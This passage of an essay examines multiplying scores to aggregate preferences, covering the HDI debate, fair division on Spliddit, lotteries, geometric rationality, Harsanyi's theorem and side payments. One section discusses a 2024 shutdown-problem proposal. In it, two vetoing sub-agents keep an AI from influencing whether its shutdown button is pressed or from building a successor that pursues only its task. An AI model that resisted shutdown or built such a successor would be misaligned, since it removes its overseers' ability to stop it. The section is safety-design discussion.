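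Francisco Rodríguez (2010), who led research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures *capabilities*, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than welfare, so nobody should read the trade-offs as the value of a life. In his view, they show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. A longer version of the reply, reprinted by PelicanWeb, adds that a country's weakest dimension automatically counts for more once a high score can't fully make up for a low one. Rodríguez also considered the effect on Africa small, since its HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

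Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that Rodríguez couldn't dismiss the trade-offs and also defend the new formula, because how far one dimension can replace another is a question about trade-offs. This seems right. The point about rich countries explains why the figure is high in Qatar, but the figure for Zimbabwe is only 51 cents because its income score is close to an arbitrary zero. Ravallion (2011) wrote that if UNDP believed growth mattered far more than longevity for Zimbabwe, it should have argued for that openly.

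He preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with p between 0 and 1, so a zero doesn't cancel the other scores. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly, and shows how to build an index without the assumptions that cause either problem.

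### A probability of zero

An expert who gives an event a probability of zero is claiming that it can't happen. If even one expert does this, the logarithmic pool of the experts' probabilities is zero too, and no later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the evidence. If two experts assign probabilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1) to two outcomes, each rules out the only outcome the other considers possible, so both products are zero and can't be rescaled to sum to 1.

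Whether a veto is a good thing depends on what the expert knows. Suppose ten doctors each think a patient is 90% likely to have a disease. Then one of them sees a negative test result and changes her estimate to 0%. Linear pooling gives 81%, so the only doctor with decisive evidence has little effect on the result. Logarithmic pooling gives 0%, which is correct if the test can't fail.

Now suppose that the test misses 1% of real cases and never gives a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the tenth doctor should say about 8% instead of 0%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is then about 85%. Allowing for a 1% miss rate in one test thus moves the group's estimate from 0% to 85%. Showing the result to the other nine doctors would be better than using either number, and all ten should then say 8%.

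### Vetoes given on purpose

A group may also give its members vetoes because nobody should act without their agreement. A surgeon must not operate on a patient who understands the operation and refuses it, however much it would help. The refusal takes away the surgeon's permission to pursue the benefits but doesn't make them worthless, as a failed refrigerator does with vaccine.

*A shutdown problem proposal* (2024) applies this idea to AI. The problem is to design a system that does useful work, stops when people press a shutdown button, and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. The proposal divides the system into two sub-agents. One pursues the normal task and plans as though nobody will press the button. The other pursues a proper shutdown and plans as though someone will. The system acts only if both agree, and otherwise takes a default action. This should keep the system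 from building a successor that pursues only the task, because the second sub-agent would expect that to turn out worse than the default action and would veto it.

The default matters here, as the baseline does in bargaining. If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown sub-agent may be happy with that and veto everything else. One commenter worried that the vetoes would also block investments. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and gains 10 points in every later period. A sub-agent that expects a shutdown after the first period counts only the loss. The reply was that the two sub-agents have different goals, so a loss for one needn't be a loss for the other. Another commenter pointed out that any sub-agent with a veto can threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share of the benefits.

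Vetoes also become a bigger problem as the number of sub-agents grows. If each sub-agent has an independent 1% chance of blocking a plan, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 2% with two sub-agents, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. A commenter raised this as an objection to extending the proposal to many different tasks, each with its own sub-agent. Someone replied that sub-agents that differ only in when they expect the button press would become more alike as their number grew. They would then tend to object to the same plans, which would keep the combined chance of a veto down. But that doesn't help if the sub-agents have unrelated goals.

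Consent by itself doesn't justify multiplying scores. If zero is the point below which a sub-agent refuses, all three sub-agents accept (9, 9, 0.01), yet the product rule ranks it below (1, 1, 1). Someone who wants only to respect refusals can remove the options that any sub-agent refuses, then rank the rest by any rule, including the sum.

### A real boundary or an artefact of the scale

A veto at zero is acceptable if the zero is a real boundary that someone has measured reliably, but not if it is an artefact of the scale. At a real boundary, something changes regardless of how we assign the numbers: the patient dies, the vaccine spoils or the person refuses.

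Many scoring methods create zeros that don't justify a veto. For example, three jobs might pay $50,000, $52,000 and $54,000. If the worst option on the list is scored 0, the first job gets 0 for salary and its product is 0, which rules it out although it pays almost as much as the others. Adding a lower-paying job to the list would move the zero, as in the grant-maker's case. A zero that moves so easily, like the HDI's income minimum, shouldn't cancel the other scores.

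Even where zero is a real boundary, poor measurement can produce a false zero. A district without clinics may report no cases of a disease because nobody has tested for it. A charity that multiplies the number of cases by the benefit of treating each one would reject this district, which may need help more than any other. If there is a 10% chance that the district has 5,000 cases and a 90% chance that it has none, the charity should multiply by the expected number of cases, which is 500.

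## What if every option leaves someone at zero?

Sometimes no option gives everyone a positive score. If two people want the same ring and nothing else, whoever doesn't get it scores zero, so the product is zero either way. Throwing the ring away also gives a product of zero, so the product rule ranks it equal to giving the ring to either person.

The problem is typical of *indivisible goods*, things that people can't split. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol inherit a ring, a piano and a lamp. Each person's utility is the sum of the values of the items they receive:

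| | Ring | Piano | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Either Ann or Ben must end up at zero, so every allocation has a product of zero.

### Count people, then multiply

Caragiannis and colleagues proposed what is now the standard remedy. Their method first finds a largest set of people who can all get positive utility at once. It then divides all the items among those people to maximize the product of their utilities, and everyone else gets nothing. If everyone can be above zero at once, the set includes everyone and the method is the ordinary product rule.

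In the example, the largest sets are Ann and Carol, or Ben and Carol. If we take Ann and Carol, Ann gets the ring and Carol gets the rest, for a product of 10 × 101 = 1,010.

A computer can find a largest set quickly. Anyone who values a bundle must value at least one item in it, so we only need to consider allocations that give each person at most one item. We draw a line from each person to every item they value, then pick as many lines as possible without using any person or item twice. The chosen lines form a *maximum matching*. Maximising the product afterwards is much harder in general, even for two people with identical values.

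The result is always efficient, meaning that no other allocation is better for someone and worse for nobody. An allocation that is worse for nobody keeps everyone in the chosen set above zero. It can't also lift an excluded person above zero, because then the chosen set would not have been a largest one. It can't raise the utility of anyone in the set either, because then the product of the set's utilities would be higher than the maximum.

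### Envy up to one good

An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Two people who both want the only ring can't achieve this, so Caragiannis and colleagues use a weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one good*. Ann may envy Ben, but his bundle must contain some item whose removal would end her envy. The removal is hypothetical and only measures how large the envy is.

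People can meet this standard by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item, but the result can be wasteful. Suppose Ann values four items at 6, 5, 4 and 3, and Ben values them at 10, 5, 1 and 3. If Ann picks first, she gets the first and third items, worth 10 to her, and Ben gets the other two, worth 8 to him. Both would gain if Ann traded her first item for Ben's two, leaving her with 12 and him with 10. The product rule gives this better allocation directly.

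An example shows why maximising the product limits envy. Suppose Ann's bundle is worth 3 to her, and Ben has three items worth 2 each to her. She would still envy him if any one of them were removed. Ben must value at least one of these items at no more than a third of his bundle. If we move that item to Ann, her utility rises from 3 to 5, and Ben keeps at least two thirds of his. The product is then at least 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 of what it was, so the original allocation didn't have the highest product.

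The general proof works the same way. It transfers one item that Ann values from Ben's bundle to hers, choosing the item for which Ben loses least per unit of Ann's gain. If Ann would still envy Ben no matter which single item was removed from his bundle, this transfer raises the product.

The argument covers only the people in the chosen set, who all have positive utilities, so we need another one for the people left out. Suppose Ben is excluded and Carol is in the set. Carol values at least one item in her bundle. If Ben valued any other item in it, we could give him that item, and both would have positive utilities. The set could then have been larger, which contradicts how we chose it. So Ben values at most one item in Carol's bundle, and removing that item ends his envy. The same holds for everyone else in the set, and Ben doesn't envy other excluded people because they have nothing.

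This guarantee means little if the one item is a house. The standard can also permit allocations that seem plainly unfair, even when nobody has to be left at zero. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, one person values two items equally and the other values only the second. Giving both items to the first person is efficient, and the other person's envy disappears if we remove one item. The product rule gives each person one item, as most people would, so avoiding a zero improves the result here.

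### Why keep the product?

Once we have chosen the set, we could divide the items by some other rule, but few limit envy as well as the product does. *Welfarist* rules choose an allocation using only people's utilities. *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) proves that, among welfarist rules that maximise a sum of some function of each person's utility, only the product, where that function is the logarithm, guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, extend the result to all welfarist rules. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that the product remains the only such rule even if the guarantee is weakened to allow envy that disappears only after removing two, ten or any other fixed number of goods.

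Dividing four identical coins between Ann and Ben shows part of the reason. Each coin is worth x to Ann and y to Ben, and only an even split keeps envy within one coin. If a rule maximizes the sum of some function of the utilities, moving Ann's second coin to Ben must therefore always lower that sum. Her loss from falling from 2x to x has to outweigh his gain from rising from 2y to 3y, however small x is. With logarithms, her loss is always log 2 ≈ 0.69 and his gain is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. With square roots, her loss approaches zero as x does, so Ben gets the coin when x is small enough.

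The same happens with any function that approaches a finite value at zero. A rule of this kind can therefore guarantee envy-freeness up to one good for all possible values only if the loss from falling to zero is infinite, which is also what produces the veto. This makes the veto harder to dismiss as a defect of the formula.

The argument needs arbitrarily small values, which many practical systems don't allow. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) finds that several other rules also guarantee envy-freeness up to one good when all utilities are whole numbers.

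### The rule on Spliddit

Spliddit is a free website for fair division that opened in 2014. The XRDS magazine article *Spliddit* describes using it to divide an estate among heirs, assets in a divorce or things that roommates bought together. Each person distributes 1,000 points among the items, in whole numbers.

Spliddit adopted the product rule on 24 May 2016, after its previous method had puzzled users. One of four brothers who had to divide more than 30 pieces of furniture tried the site's demonstration with three people and five items, where each person assigned 200 points to every item. The previous method gave three items to one person and one to each of the others. The product rule gives two people two items each and the third person one, because 400 × 400 × 200 is more than 600 × 200 × 200.

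The software chooses the set of people by matching before it does any multiplication. It then maximises the sum of logarithms, using straight lines that agree with the logarithm at every whole number of points from 1 upwards. The lines don't reproduce the infinite drop at zero, so the program also requires that everyone in the set get at least one point, which the matching guarantees is possible.

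Caragiannis and colleagues judge it "highly unlikely" that every allocation will have a product of zero in practice. This happens only if some group of people value fewer items between them than the group has members. With two people, both must put all 1,000 points on the same item. With three, either two of them must do this or all three must put all their points on the same two items. Data from Spliddit make the judgement plausible, since over 95% of the site's divisions of indivisible goods involved at most three people, and there were about three items per person on average.

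The judgement doesn't apply to problems with more people than goods. If ten patients need one kidney, every allocation leaves at least nine of them at zero. Each patient alone is then a largest set of people who can be kept above zero, so the method doesn't determine who gets the kidney.

The site stopped working in 2022. Procaccia, a co-author of the product method, reports on his web page that two colleagues have since revived the site.

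### Which of the largest sets?

The original method lets us choose arbitrarily between equally large sets. Its guarantees hold whichever set we take, so they don't help us choose between Ann and Ben. A coin toss would at least give both of them a chance of getting the ring.

In *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020), Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues also use the product for this choice. They consider all allocations that give as many people as possible a utility above zero, whoever those people are, and choose the one with the highest product of positive utilities. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) uses the same definition for problems where only some allocations are allowed, and a proof in *Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025) treats zero products the same way.

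In the inheritance example, this still leaves a tie, because Ann and Ben both value the ring at 10. If Ben valued it at 20, he would get it, since 20 × 101 is more than 10 × 101. But multiplying all of Ann's values by 3 would then give her the ring, although her preferences would be the same. The refinement therefore gives up scale invariance to determine who is left out.

Spliddit's 1,000 points provide a common unit, but not a neutral one. Suppose Ann puts all her points on a ring, Carol puts all of hers on a piano, and Ben puts 900 on the ring and 100 on the piano. Only two people can get something, and the highest product, 1,000 × 1,000, leaves out Ben. He would have tied with Ann if he had put everything on the ring, so he loses out under the refinement because he likes both items.

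Amanatidis and colleagues also deal with items that nobody values, because they want to meet a stricter standard: envy must disappear whichever item we remove. Suppose the estate includes a worthless broken radio. If Ann gets the ring and the radio, Ben still envies her after we remove the radio. Amanatidis and colleagues therefore give worthless items to someone with the lowest utility, in this case Ben.

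With these conventions, they prove that the rule meets the stricter standard whenever every value is one of two numbers, such as 0 and 1. With three different numbers, the rule can fail. For example, let Ann value three items at 9, 10 and 11, and Ben value them at 10, 9 and 11. The highest product is 210, and one way to reach it is to give Ann the second item and Ben the other two. Ann would still envy Ben if we removed the first item from his share, because she values the third item at 11 and her own at 10.

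### When almost nothing counts as something

Under this method, any positive utility, however small, lifts a person above zero. Suppose Ben finds he likes the piano very slightly, at 0.001. All three heirs can now be above zero, but only if Ann gets the ring, Ben the piano and Carol the lamp.

| Ben's value for the piano | Ann gets | Ben gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 | 1 |

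Carol loses 99% of her utility so that Ben can have a ten-thousandth of what the ring would give him. We can see that this is a bad exchange without a common unit, because each figure is a ratio between two utilities of the same person.

The fairness guarantees don't require it either. The old allocation is still efficient, because Ben can get the piano only at Carol's expense. It is also envy-free up to one good, because Ben's slight envy of Carol disappears if we remove the piano. Its only drawback is that it leaves one person at zero when another allocation leaves nobody there.

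On Spliddit, the smallest positive value is one point. If Ann puts 1,000 points on the ring, Ben puts 999 on the ring and 1 on the piano, and Carol puts 990 on the piano and 10 on the lamp, then Carol gets 10 points. If Ben had not put that one point on the piano, Carol would get all 1,000.

Ben may regret that point as well. If he had put all his points on the ring and a coin toss had settled the tie with Ann, he would have had an even chance of getting the ring. By admitting that he likes the piano a little, he ensures that he gets the piano instead. Caragiannis and colleagues don't consider manipulation, such as hiding that he likes the piano, a major issue on Spliddit, because people submit their points privately and mostly don't know how the method works. But Ben can also lose the ring by reporting honestly or making a slip.

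In *Algorithmic Stability in Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods Among Two Agents*, Menon and Larson (2020) look for methods under which a small mistake in someone's reported values has only a small effect on what that person gets. In one of their examples, two people divide four items, and one misstates her values by at most two points each. The product rule then gives her one item instead of two, reducing her utility by about 38%.

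Errors in scores close to zero can do far more harm. Suppose Ann gives a car 999 points and a bicycle 1, while Ben gives them 998 and 2. Ann gets the car, because 999 × 2 is more than 1 × 998. If she enters 997 and 3 by mistake, she gets the bicycle, because 3 × 998 is more than 997 × 2. The few points that both people gave the bicycle decide who gets the car, and Ann's true utility falls from 999 to 1. Menon and Larson prove that the product rule and three other well-known methods, including one that maximises the lowest utility, allow losses of this size.

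The study leaves out values of exactly zero, because no method that is efficient and envy-free up to one good can limit the jump there at all. If both people give the car 999 points and the bicycle 1, one of them, say Ann, has to get the bicycle. If she then enters 1,000 and 0 instead, an efficient method can't give her the bicycle, so she gets either the car or nothing. The two-step method gives her the car, because that is the only way to keep both people above zero.

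Counting people first settles how to handle exact zeros, but a score just above zero can still decide the outcome because a small gain there counts for so much. In the inheritance example, treating Ben's 0.001 as zero would give the piano back to Carol. Someone would then have to decide how small a score must be to count as zero.

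## Can lotteries or side payments lift everyone above zero?

Suppose Alice and Bob both want the same hat, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. The utilities are (1, 0) if Alice gets it and (0, 1) if Bob does, so both products are zero. But they could also toss a coin. If Alice gets the hat with probability p, her expected utility is p and Bob's is 1 − p, and the product of the two is

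p(1 − p).

The product is zero if either of them is sure to get the hat, and highest, at 0.25, if a fair coin decides. With unequal weights, the weighted product is highest when Alice's probability of getting the hat equals her weight.

Lotteries also weaken the third sub-agent's veto in the choice between P = (9, 9, 0) and Q = (1, 1, 1). If a lottery selects Q with probability q, and P otherwise, the expected utilities are 9 − 8q for the first two sub-agents and q for the third. Their product is highest at q = 3/8, where the expected utilities are (6, 6, 0.375) and the product is 13.5, compared with 1 for Q. Relative to P, the first two sub-agents lose a third of their utility under this lottery, instead of the eight ninths they would lose under Q.

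In the inheritance example, a coin toss for the ring gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 5 each and leaves Carol with the piano and the lamp. Ben's slight liking for the piano then no longer affects who gets it. A 1% chance of getting it would raise his expected utility only from 5 to 5.00001 and lower Carol's by about 1%. That would reduce the product, so Carol keeps the piano.

A lottery can't help a sub-agent who gets zero from every option. It can also fail when losing is worse than getting nothing. If whoever wins the hat scores 1 and the loser feels humiliated and scores −2, a fair coin gives Alice and Bob an expected score of −0.5 each, and no biased coin puts both above zero. The product for the fair coin is positive (0.25) only because both expected scores are negative.

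### Average first or multiply first?

The figure of 0.25 depends on the order of the calculation:

| Calculation for a fair coin | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each person's utility over the two results, then multiply across people | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Multiply across people within each result, then average the products | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |

The product of the expectations measures people's prospects before the toss, and the expectation of the product measures what they have afterwards. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, a lottery can score higher than every outcome it mixes only because the product of the expectations multiplies one person's average utility by another's.

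Multiplying people's expected utilities ignores whether they win together. Suppose one coin gives Alice and Bob 10 each on heads and nothing on tails, while a second gives 10 to Alice alone on heads and 10 to Bob alone on tails. Each person expects 5 from either coin, so the product of the expectations is 25 for both coins. The expectation of the product is 50 for the first coin and 0 for the second. Someone who wants people to end up equal has a reason to prefer the first coin, but the product of expectations doesn't reflect it.

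### Geometric rationality

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) began a series of essays on what Garrabrant calls *geometric rationality*. In the version that applies here, a group combines its members' expected utilities using a weighted geometric mean. The group accepts the coin toss for the hat, so it must reject one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the *independence axiom*, which says that a component shared by two lotteries doesn't affect the choice between them.

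The group is indifferent between giving the hat to Alice and giving it to Bob, since both products are zero. If each option is mixed with an even chance that Bob gets the hat, the first becomes a fair coin toss and the second remains a certain win for Bob. By the independence axiom, the group should still be indifferent, but it prefers the toss.

A later essay in the series defends this with a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who have to decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, with a probability of 80%. He would love to go there, and Alice likes it as much as Boston. The essay gives no utilities, but these fit the story:

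| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Without California, Alice and Bob choose Boston, where the product of their utilities is 6, over Atlanta, where it is 3. With an 80% chance of California, the plan "California, otherwise Boston" gives Alice 2 and Bob 8.6, for a product of 17.2. The plan "California, otherwise Atlanta" gives them 2.2 and 8.2, for a product of about 18. Bob already does so well from the chance of California that Alice should get her preferred city if the offer falls through. Their choice between Atlanta and Boston thus depends on what California would have given them, even though they only move to one of those cities if they can't go to California.

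According to the essay, this is a preference for fairness, not a mistake. The preference takes into account what could have happened as well as what did. The couple would also stick with Atlanta after losing the offer, even though Boston would then have the higher product.

The weighted geometric mean requires non-negative utilities, so we may have to shift the scales first, and the shift can change which compromise the group reaches. If we raise all of Bob's utilities by 1, so that he scores 1 without the hat and 2 with it, the product becomes p(2 − p), which is highest at p = 1, where Alice gets the hat for certain. The case for a fair coin therefore depends on treating "no hat" as zero for both, or at least on shifting both scales equally.

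### Harsanyi's theorem

The most important argument against geometric rationality is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a group and each of its members have preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose also that the group respects the Pareto principle for lotteries: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if every member prefers one, so does the group. Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

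The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that the group's value for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each member's expected utility lies halfway between the original two. The group also has to follow expected utility theory, so its value must lie halfway too. The same reasoning applies to mixtures in other proportions, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) meets this condition for all of them.

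If p is Alice's chance of getting the hat, a weighted sum with weight a for Alice and b for Bob is ap + b(1 − p). Maximizing this sum gives Alice the hat for certain if a is larger, and Bob if b is larger. If the weights are equal, all lotteries are equally good, including one that Alice is sure to win. No weights make the fair coin strictly best, so some defenders of geometric rationality read the theorem as an impossibility result. Alice and Bob would both agree to a fair coin, but neither would agree to weights that give the hat to the other.

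Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's use of the independence axiom for groups because it makes only the final result matter, not the process that led to it. Under the axiom, a society that tosses a coin for an indivisible good is no better than one that gives it to a favourite. Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, argue more generally that principles for societal decisions should come from a society's norms instead of from how individuals behave.

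*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, however, warns against trusting intuitions about equality here. A utility of 2 doesn't mean "twice as much goodness" in the everyday sense, so intuitions about sharing good things are a poor guide to sharing utility. This is a good reply for money. If each extra dollar matters less to its owner, a sum of utilities already favours an even split, and adding a preference for equality may count the same consideration twice. But the reply doesn't explain away the appeal of the coin toss, because nobody can split the hat and each person's utility is the same however they decide who gets it.

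Someone who wants to keep the independence axiom can instead include how a result came about in the description of the outcome. "Bob lost a fair toss" and "Alice got the hat because she is the favourite" could then count as different outcomes, and the group could give the first a higher value. This lets the group value fairness within expected utility theory. But the value it gives an outcome then no longer depends only on how well each person does, unless Alice and Bob themselves care about the toss.

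### After the coin has fallen

Suppose the coin lands in Alice's favour. The utilities are now (1, 0), so the product is zero again. A new toss would have a product of 0.25, so a group that reapplies the rule after each toss will toss again whichever way the coin lands, and will never hand over the hat.

This can also leave the group worse off. Suppose every toss after the first lowers each person's utility by 0.01. After the first toss, another would give each of them an expected utility of 0.49, for a product of about 0.24, which is better than zero. The same reasoning applies after the second toss and the third. After 49 extra tosses, each person has lost 0.49 for an even chance of gaining 1. Every toss followed the rule, but both would have expected far more by stopping after the first.

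The couple face a similar problem. If their plan was to fall back on Boston, they would pay a little to change it to Atlanta while the offer is still open. If the offer then falls through and they compare the two cities from scratch, they would pay again to change back. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*, because the couple have paid twice to end up where they started.

*On The Independence Axiom* examines how much this argument proves. It relies on a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, which derives the independence axiom from two assumptions. *Dynamic consistency* means that people carry out their plans, and *consequentialism* here means that at each point they consider only what can still happen. Someone who is dynamically consistent but not consequentialist can violate the independence axiom without becoming a money pump. Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice* in a 1990 book.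 A resolute couple moves to Atlanta because they planned to, and a resolute group tosses only once for the same reason.

The essay also describes *sophisticated choice*, in which people predict what they will want later and plan around it. This also protects them from the pump, but it doesn't help Alice and Bob much. They would foresee always wanting another toss, so a single toss wouldn't settle who gets the hat. They would need to hand the hat and the coin to someone else, who gives the hat to the winner and leaves.

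Bargaining theory has a simpler answer for people who can own things. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that whoever wins the toss has a right to the hat. If Alice wins, the disagreement point becomes (1, 0). She can then refuse a second toss, which would lower her expected utility to 0.5, below her new baseline. Because this solution changes the zero point after the toss, it requires an agreement that everyone treats as binding. It is less natural for one person with two goals, because that person could withdraw any right given to either goal.

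Despite these replies, Bob still ends up with nothing. The lottery's only advantage under the product rule is that it raises his expected utility above zero. An even chance may be enough when the prize is a hat, but an equal lottery among the ten patients who need one kidney gives each a 10% chance, and nine still go without.

### Multiplying over possible results

A different rule multiplies utilities across the possible results of a gamble instead of across people. It raises the utility of each result to the power of that result's probability, then multiplies the resulting numbers together to get the gamble's *geometric expectation*. A coin toss between utilities of 4 and 9 has an ordinary expectation of 6.5 and a geometric expectation of √(4 × 9) = 6.

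Geometric expectation can't justify tossing a coin for the hat. Alice's geometric expectation is √(1 × 0) = 0, and so is Bob's. Even with positive utilities, the geometric expectation of a gamble never exceeds its best result. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) shows that maximising the geometric expectation is the same as maximising the ordinary expectation of the logarithm of utility, so it stays within expected utility theory. For a group to prefer a coin toss to both of its results, we have to average each person's utility over the results before multiplying across people.

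Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* examines what the rule would mean for moral choices. The rule does well when results compound. In one example, a population of a million people grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% in each generation, depending on a coin flip. The ordinary expectation grows by 5% per generation and reaches about 132 million after 100 generations. But heads followed by tails multiplies the population by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a run with 50 heads and 50 tails leaves only about 5,000 people. The average is high because a few very lucky runs produce enormous populations. The geometric expectation describes the typical run, in which the population is multiplied by about 0.949 per generation.

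Professional gamblers use the same idea, called the *Kelly criterion*, to decide how much to bet. Suppose a fair coin pays ten times your stake if you win. You maximise your expected wealth by staking everything, but if you keep doing so you will eventually lose it all. Staking 9/20 of your wealth each time maximises the geometric expectation instead.

The veto at zero returns when a possible result has a utility of zero. The exponents are now probabilities, and like a tiny weight, a tiny probability doesn't prevent the veto. If extinction has a utility of zero, any gamble that risks it has a geometric expectation of zero, so a 1% chance of extinction ties with a 99% chance. Anyone who thinks that no disaster has a probability of exactly zero would have to give every real option a score of zero.

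Harwood breaks the tie by replacing extinction with a small positive population, comparing the two gambles, and letting that population shrink towards zero. The gamble with the lower chance of extinction then always ranks higher, and other outcomes matter only if the chances are equal. This method ranks a 1% chance of extinction above a 99% chance, as it should. But it also ranks the certain loss of 99.9% of the population above a one in 10^100,000 chance of extinction, however large the population would be if extinction were avoided. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition rules out such rankings because it requires that a small enough risk be worth taking.

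The ranking also depends on what we count as zero. In another case, 1,000 people will die unless we act, and we can either save one of them for certain or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving under the first option and a 1% chance under the second, so all 1,000 would vote for the second. If we count only the lives saved, the second option has a geometric expectation of zero and the first ranks higher. If we instead count everyone alive, including a million people who are in no danger, the geometric expectations are 1,000,001 for the first option and about 1,000,010 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Harwood finds this dependence on unaffected people counterintuitive, but he partly defends it by suggesting that learning we are alone in the universe might reasonably make us more careful.

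In a 2024 forum debate about the rule, one commenter argued that it suits wealth but not welfare. Doubling your money and halving it cancel out, and losing everything is much worse than doubling is good. Wealth also has a natural zero, whereas welfare can be negative, with no obvious limit to how bad it can get. The geometric expectation doesn't work with negative scores.

Another commenter thought the question was confused because a person's utility function is by definition the one whose ordinary expectation they maximise, so averaging it in some other way makes no sense. If asked to write down scores for a robot that would act for him, he would first find out how the robot averages them, then choose scores that would produce the behaviour he wanted. The reply was that "utility" can also mean how good an outcome is, and that we can agree on this before deciding how to handle risk. Some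 preferences, such as avoiding one outcome no matter what, also can't be represented by the ordinary expectation of finite scores. The commenter answered that nobody can hold that preference and also want to achieve another outcome no matter what, because a gamble between the two would make no sense, and that allowing only one of these two kinds of preference seems arbitrary.

The objection about wealth and welfare seems the stronger of the two. The growth argument is about a single quantity that compounds and cannot recover from ruin. It gives no reason to treat missing out on a hat, or having the lowest score on a welfare scale, as ruin.

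### Paying the loser

A lottery still leaves one person with nothing. Money can lift both above zero for certain. Suppose the hat is worth $60 to Alice and $100 to Bob, and their utilities rise in a straight line with money. A coin toss gives them $30 and $50 in expectation, for a product of 1,500. If Bob takes the hat and pays Alice x dollars, the product is

x(100 − x),

which is highest at $50. Each of them then has a gain worth $50, for a product of 2,500. Bob does as well as he would on average with the toss, Alice does better, and neither has a reason to ask for another toss.

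The payment works because it enlarges the feasible set. Alice gets no share of the hat, but with the payment she doesn't need one. Payments can also improve P, which has scores of (9, 9, 0). If the three sub-agents value money equally and a dollar is worth one point, the first two can pay the third $3 each. The scores become (6, 6, 6), with a product of 216, compared with 13.5 for the best lottery between P and Q.

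*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes the point with a more extreme case. Alice and Bob have to divide 100 tokens. Judging by the discussion below the post, Alice can exchange each token for one cent and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, the product rule gives them 50 each, since it ignores units. Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. But if Bob took all the tokens, he would have another $500 million, and any payment above 50 cents would leave Alice better off. With payments allowed, the product rule gives Bob all the tokens and has him pay Alice $500 million, which leaves each of them with $500 million.

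When everyone's utility rises linearly with money and everyone has enough to make the payments, the product rule always selects the option with the highest total value and splits the gain equally. Moving a baseline changes the payments but not the chosen option, as long as there is a gain to share. If Alice and Bob each owned 50 tokens from the start, Bob would still end up with all of them, but his payment to Alice would fall to about $250 million.

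Side payments also remove the oddity in the couple's plan. If each point in their table is worth the same amount of money, Boston totals 5 and Atlanta 4, so they should fall back on Boston whatever the chance of California, with Bob paying Alice for her loss. One critic of the example suggested this. The reply was that the example assumes efficient compensation isn't possible, which is why it involves a decision as large as where to spend the rest of one's life.

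One commenter thought the equal split of the tokens was unfair to Bob, because it gives him no credit for his much better exchange rate. The reply was that Alice's agreement is just as necessary as Bob's, and that the exchange rates were a matter of luck. If Bob had paid to acquire his rate, he should get his costs back first.

Prices give some information about people's utilities, although another commenter objected that utilities are private and that we can't compare them. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. The bids show who would pay most, but they measure how much someone needs the item only if everyone can afford to bid what it is worth to them. If Alice has only $10, she can't bid more than that for a medicine, however ill she is.

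In other cases, payment isn't available. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Most countries forbid buying or selling kidneys. Payment doesn't raise the score of a moral theory, or of an objective in a designed system, unless the money can be spent on something that does.

Influence over later decisions can sometimes replace money as a side payment. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points to work by Andrew Critch on a single AI system that serves several people with different beliefs. The system adds up their utilities, giving more weight over time to people whose predictions come true, so they are in effect betting their influence on their predictions. Similarly, Bob could let Alice have the hat in return for the final say on where they go on holiday. If Bob cares only about the hat, Alice has nothing to offer him, and they have to toss a coin for it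 instead.

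## What does a floor or an added constant change?

Lotteries and payments change what the sub-agents can get. If neither is available, people who want to keep multiplying the scores can change the scores instead. They can set a *floor* δ, replacing every score below δ with δ, or add a positive *smoothing constant* ℓ to every score, as UNDP does when it adds a year to everyone's schooling.

Both repairs remove the veto and put P = (9, 9, 0) above R = (0, 0, 0), as the strong Pareto principle requires. Whether P also beats Q = (1, 1, 1) depends on the size of the constant:

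| Constant | P with a floor | Q with a floor | P with the constant added | Q with the constant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| 0.0125 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 0.02 | 1.62 | 1 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
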